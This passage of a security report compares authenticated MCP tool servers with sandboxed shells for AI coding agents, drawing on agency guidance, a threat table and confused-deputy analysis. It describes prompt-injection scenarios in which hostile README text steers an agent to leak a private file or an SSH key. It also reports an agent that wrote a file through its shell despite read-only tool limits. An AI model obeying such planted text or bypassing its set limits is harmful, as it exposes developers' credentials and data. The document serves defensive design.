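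The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of them, but its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as seeking comments. NIST plans to build an example system with commercial products and publish a guide to it. Until then, NIST advises companies to use existing standards, replace long-lived keys with narrow temporary credentials, and run local agents in a sandbox or similarly restricted environment.

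The six agencies give more definite guidance. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also recommend an approved list of tools and versions, temporary credentials for powerful actions, and a gradual rollout in which agents gain freedom as the company learns how they behave. Companies should plan for unexpected behaviour and put the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency.

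Human approval is the hardest of the agencies' recommendations to apply to coding agents. They want a person to approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as sending data out over the network. A coding agent may contact a package registry or code host dozens of times during one task. Approving every connection would bring back approval fatigue, which NIST also warns about. A company could instead approve a few destinations in advance and prompt only for unfamiliar ones. The agencies say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

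The agencies make more than 100 recommendations without ranking them, which is a lot for a small company to work through. The advice to stick to low-risk tasks is also far from current practice at Anthropic, which routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service. An agent that fixes tests in a public code library would fit the guidance fairly well, provided it can't reach the developer's other credentials, but one that deploys code to a hospital's live systems would not.

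## Is an authenticated protocol safer than a shell with limits?

In late February 2026, the developer Eric Holmes published a blog post titled "MCP is dead. Long live the CLI". A CLI, or command-line interface, is a program, such as GitHub's `gh`, that a person or an agent controls by typing commands. Holmes argued that these programs already have working ways to sign in, so an agent with a shell doesn't need a new protocol. The post reached the front page of Hacker News. In March, an executive at the AI search company Perplexity told developers the company was moving away from MCP internally, although Descope points out that Perplexity still runs a public MCP server.

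Tiwari, who writes for the website MCP Playground, counts five complaints in Holmes's post: MCP's tool descriptions take up too much of the model's input, and MCP is hard to debug, combine with other tools, sign in to and keep running. Most of these concern convenience or cost. In the Hacker News discussion, Holmes stood by the point about combining tools but called the other arguments "debatable".

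In *MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!*, Charles Chen (2026) replied that critics were confusing local servers with remote ones. Chen sees little use for local servers. With a remote server, a company can keep its API keys in one place, have each developer log in through OAuth, and record which tools people use. When an engineer leaves, the company revokes one token, and the engineer never had the API keys. In *MCPs, CLIs, and skills*, Jiquan Ngiam added that a company can limit each agent session to a few named tools, which is hard to do consistently across CLIs.

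Many of MCP's defenders sell products that depend on it. Ngiam's company, MintMCP (2026), offers a gateway that controls which data and tools agents can use. Descope sells login services for MCP servers. *MCP vs CLI Tools*, which makes the most detailed security case for MCP, is by the marketing chief of Stacklok, which has an MCP platform. Chen, who built an MCP system for internal use at the software company Motion, has a less obvious interest. Sacra's *Prefer CLI When Available* quotes Zach Lloyd, who sees no strong reason to use MCP where a CLI already exists. Lloyd also has a commercial interest, since he runs Warp, which makes a terminal for coding agents.

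The two sides disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Stacklok and Descope both recommend CLIs for a developer working alone. In *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026), Anthropic, which created MCP, suggests CLIs for local work and MCP for agents in the cloud. Aparna Sinha supports MCP in *MCP is the Fastest-Growing Protocol in AI History* (2026) but finds local MCP servers not much safer than CLIs. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how an agent should reach a remote service such as GitHub or a company database.

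### Where the credentials are

Stacklok's main argument is about credentials. Suppose an agent needs to look up one customer in a live database. With a CLI, the database password is in an environment variable or a file on the machine where the agent runs, so any program there may be able to read it. With MCP, the agent calls a tool named `query_user` with the customer's number. The MCP server adds the password, runs the query and returns the result.

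This is an advantage if the server runs on another machine, but not if a local server keeps the password in a configuration file that the agent's shell can read.

Developers can also keep credentials away from the agent without MCP. In Claude Code on the web, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the real GitHub token and adds it to approved requests. One Hacker News user built something similar with two containers, one running Claude and a second holding all the credentials. When Claude uses `gh`, the command goes to the second container, where a small program allows only certain operations.

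So the protection comes from keeping the credential in a separate place. MCP provides a standard way to do this, so a company doesn't have to build a separate arrangement for every service. That helps a company with 50 services a good deal, but makes very little difference to a developer who uses only GitHub.

### Six threats and three measures

Isolation, scoped tokens and protocol authentication protect against different risks. These ratings assume that each measure is set up correctly and used without the other two.

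| Threat | Isolation | Scoped tokens | Protocol authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger calls a tool server | Weak: it confines the server, but the stranger can still use the server's tools | Partial: the stranger gets only what the server's own token allows | Strong: the server refuses callers without a valid token |
| Hostile text in a repository steers the agent | Partial: it blocks hidden files and unapproved hosts, but not misuse of approved ones | Partial: the agent can misuse only the access it has | None: the agent is a genuine caller |
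| The agent makes a mistake | Strong for files outside the project, none for writable files inside it | Partial: they limit mistakes at remote services, but not on the laptop | None: the mistaken request comes from a genuine caller |
| An attacker tricks the user | Partial: it can keep credentials out of reach, unless the user turns it off | Partial: the user's agent has less access to misuse | Weak: a consent page may reveal an unfamiliar client, but the user can still approve it |
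| An attacker steals a token | Partial: it can prevent some thefts, but doesn't help afterwards | Strong: the thief gets few actions for a short time | Partial: other servers reject the token, but the intended server accepts it |
| A malicious package or tool server runs | Strong if it runs inside the sandbox, none if it runs outside | Partial: it can misuse only the access of the tokens it obtains | Weak: a login doesn't check what the code does, though a token for one server won't work at another |

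Protocol authentication is the only strong measure against a stranger, but it does little about hostile text or mistakes. The home-directory deletions of July 2026, for example, were mistakes that authentication would not have prevented. Counting the strong entries would be a poor way to choose a measure, because the threats aren't equally common. Strangers may be the main danger for the team of 20 that shares a GitHub server, while a developer who uses only local stdio servers doesn't face them at all.

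The login procedure can also introduce flaws. According to Model Context Protocol guidance, a malicious server can give the client a harmful login address. If the client opens this address through a shell, it may run the attacker's command. Clients must therefore accept only ordinary web addresses and open them without a shell. A stdio server has no such login step, so it avoids this risk.

### Why a login can't detect hostile text

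A server that checks tokens can identify the calling agent but not the reason for the call. This is the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

Hardy's example comes from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. A user told the compiler to save debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Nobody had lied about who they were, the user was allowed to run the compiler, and the compiler was allowed to write in that directory.

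Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing file. An agent whose only credential is a token for one repository has some of the same protection, because hostile text can't get it to use credentials it doesn't have.

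But a compiler's programmers know which part of their code writes the statistics and which writes the user's output, whereas a language model has no such division between the developer's request and a README. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He doubts that anyone will fully solve this problem and advises developers to plan as if an attacker could use the agent's tools directly.

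Suppose the README in the running example tells the agent to include a private file in its pull request. If the agent obeys, it calls the team's MCP server with a token that passes every check, and the server opens the pull request. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines this kind of attack as follows: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

An access token doesn't show whether a stranger's README prompted a call, so a server would need other information to catch this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes keeping two records, one of who gave the agent its authority and one of where the text behind each action came from. The token covers only part of the first record.

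David C also describes a simple rule that doesn't require tracing every sentence. When a model reads someone's text, its permissions drop to those that person would have. The rule would work well for an agent that sorts emails from the public, but a coding agent would lose permission to push as soon as it read a stranger's package documentation. In the running example, that happens before the agent finishes the task. The developer could have a second agent read the documentation and pass on a summary, but Anthropic warns that attacks can spread this way if the main agent trusts a summary more than the original text.

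Named tools do make it easier to inspect results. Anthropic says that tool calls in Claude Code and Claude Cowork go through proxies that can examine the results before the model reads them. A small, fast model can do this, though it will miss some attacks, as any classifier does. The same approach could work for shell output.

### What the late start shows

Critics of MCP often point out that its first version had no authorization mechanism. They are right, and this weakens a common claim about the protocol's design. Descope describes MCP as designed "with these layers and extensions in mind", meaning features such as scoped tokens, consent and audit records. The developers may have planned to add such features, but anyone who adopted MCP in 2024 had to provide authentication separately.

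Zhou and colleagues suggest that security may vary so much among MCP servers partly because MCP changed rapidly from trusted local programs to an OAuth-based design.

A new server that follows the July 2026 authorization rules checks a token on every request, so the gaps in the 2024 version don't show that the current version is insecure. Missing rules in 2024 also can't fully explain insecure servers, because the most common flaw that Zhou and colleagues found, unrestricted client registration, came from the 2025 rules.

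Defaults seem to matter more than the protocol's age. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* examined 179 addresses from two public registries and found that 94.6% of the servers on commercial hosting platforms enforced OAuth 2.1 with PKCE. These servers use the same protocol as the open ones, but the hosting company added a login. Servers in a public registry may be better maintained than the forgotten test servers that turn up in an internet search, so the figure doesn't describe MCP servers in general.

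Other software was once less secure and has improved. David C gives the example of SQL injection, a flaw that lets text typed into a web page run as a database command. These attacks peaked around 2010, when few websites were protected, and are now rare because better defaults spread. Missing logins look like a similar problem, because the fix is known and hosting companies can apply it for everyone, but prompt injection has no equivalent fix.

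Some of MCP's defenders wrongly assume that every server follows a written rule. Stacklok and Descope both describe OAuth as mandatory for remote servers, although the specification leaves authorization optional. Researchers found more than 135,000 installations of OpenClaw, an AI agent, exposed to the internet. Sinha argues that remote MCP would have made this impossible, because the user's machine has no open port for strangers to find. But the remote server does have an open port, and Censys counted 12,520 MCP servers that strangers could reach without credentials.

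### Few tools and no shell

People who call MCP safer are often also thinking of the benefit of replacing a shell with a few named tools, which has little to do with authentication. An agent with three named tools and no shell can do much less harm than one that can run any command, even if nobody checks who is calling. For example, a local stdio server whose only tool reads the calendar is very limited, although it has no login. But a remote server with a tool that runs arbitrary commands is about as dangerous as a shell on that machine, even if its OAuth login is perfect.

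Ngiam's company shows how useful narrow tools can be. It runs more than ten agents on schedules, some every ten minutes. One can read transcripts of sales calls but can't send email. Another can write notes and draft emails. A third can open pull requests but needs approval to commit to the repository. Nobody watches these agents work, so Ngiam sets their limits in advance on the server.

A tool server can also allow an agent to do less than its token permits. A contributor to both `gh` and GitHub's MCP server explains in *The Nuclear Football* that an agent with a CLI can do everything its token permits. The contributor refused to merge a change that would have let agents add SSH keys to a user's GitHub account through the MCP server, even where the token allowed it. An attacker who got an agent to add a key could have kept access to the account afterwards.

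A server that limits the agent's tools is particularly valuable when a service has only broad tokens. A commenter on Hacker News gave the example of an email provider whose users want an agent to read messages but not send them. If the provider offers only one key that does both, a server that offers only a reading tool keeps the agent from sending messages, as long as the agent can't get the key.

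The number of tools a server offers is a poor measure of how much an agent can do through it. Anthropic recommends that services with hundreds of operations offer a few tools that accept code, and cites Cloudflare's server, where two tools cover about 2,500 operations. The agent writes a short script, which the server runs in a sandbox. This saves a lot of space in the model's input, but a user who approves the tool called "execute" has almost no indication of what the script will do. Safety then depends mostly on the permissions set at the service.

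People also don't always use the limits they have. Ngiam admits that most developers who connect Claude Code to GitHub or to Linear, a tool for tracking work, never turn off dangerous tools such as delete functions, because it's tedious. Developers can also set such limits without MCP, since Claude Code's permission rules apply to shell commands and web requests as well as MCP tools, according to guidance from the University of Vermont. MCP's advantage here is precision. A rule can block the tool for deleting a repository by name, while anyone writing a rule about shell commands has to guess how the agent will write the command.

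A coding agent usually keeps its shell, which undoes much of the benefit of an authenticated protocol. An unofficial guide to Claude Code describes a user who tried to make an agent read-only by listing three tools for reading and searching. The agent still wrote a file through the shell, which the user hadn't blocked. A carefully chosen set of GitHub tools could fail in the same way. If `gh` is installed and logged in, the agent can open a pull request through the MCP server and delete a branch through the shell.

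Removing the shell isn't practical for most programming. A developer could replace it with a "run tests" tool, but an agent that also writes the tests could use them to run shell commands, so the tool would still need a sandbox.

### Local servers outside the sandbox

Moving an action from the shell to a local MCP server can give the agent more access. In Anthropic's products, these servers run outside Claude Code's built-in sandbox and Claude Cowork's virtual machine.

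Suppose the developer in the running example has blocked the sandboxed shell from reading the home directory, then installs a local MCP server that searches documents. The server has a bug that lets it open any file. A poisoned README could lead the agent to request an SSH key through this server, which can read the key because it runs with the developer's full permissions. The server is then a confused deputy. Authentication between the agent and the server wouldn't stop the request, because it would confirm only that the right agent is calling.

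The MCP project recommends that clients run local servers in a sandbox with very few permissions, and add more only when the user approves. It sensibly lists containers as a suitable method, but it also lists chroot, which is odd given the Linux manual's warning. Claude Code and Cowork don't follow this recommendation by default. Developers who want this protection can run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, as Anthropic describes, or confine each server separately.

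None of this applies to a remote server, which has no access to the laptop's files unless the agent sends them.

### The case for a confined shell

A shell with limits is the better choice for a developer who works alone on a project and uses services with good CLIs and narrow tokens. The agent has to run code, so the developer needs a sandbox with or without an MCP server. Once the sandbox hides the developer's other credentials and the agent has a short-lived token for one repository, a local GitHub MCP server would add very little protection, but it would add another program with the developer's full access and probably another key in a configuration file.

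The shell also has practical advantages. Models are trained on many examples of common commands, and they can pass the output of one command to the next. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, reported no longer using MCP with coding agents because command-line tools worked better. Tiwari, whose website is about MCP, agrees that a CLI is better if the agent has a shell, a good CLI exists and the user is a developer on their own machine.

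Tiwari's conditions leave out the sandbox, which is what makes this choice safe. An unconfined shell with the developer's full GitHub permissions meets all three. CLIs do have working sign-in, as Holmes said, but it usually lets the agent do everything the developer can.

### The case for a remote server

The case for MCP is strongest when the agent has no shell, works without supervision, or acts for many people. A company might run an agent that answers employees' questions about their holidays and expenses. It needs perhaps four tools and no shell. If each employee logs in separately, the agent can see only that person's records, and the company can check who asked for what. Giving this agent a shell and a shared password would be much more dangerous, even with a sandbox, because the sandbox wouldn't stop it from using that password to read other employees' records.

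For some services, MCP is also the only option. A Hacker News commenter who runs OpenAI's MCP team wrote that most companies building MCP servers have no CLI, and many have no public API. Chen points out in the August follow-up that a company already running web services can protect and monitor an MCP server with much the same tools.

These benefits depend on the company setting the server up well. Descope, which has an interest in selling MCP products, concedes that the protocol doesn't provide controls such as audit records or the separation of customers' data "for free". The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) reports that Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft, an MCP maintainer, said at a panel in April 2026 that no single protocol would solve every security problem. Another maintainer, Clare Liguori of AWS, valued MCP mainly as a "control point" where a company can restrict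 what agents do.

### Using both

A company's coding agent usually needs both approaches. In the running example, the agent could edit files and run tests in a sandboxed shell that contains no GitHub credentials. To push the branch and open the pull request, it would call the team's remote MCP server, which checks the developer's token and offers only those two actions. The server would hold a GitHub token limited to the team's repositories.

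This works only if the agent has no other way to act as the developer on GitHub. If the shell can still read an old token and connect to GitHub, the agent can push to any of the developer's 40 repositories without going through the MCP server.
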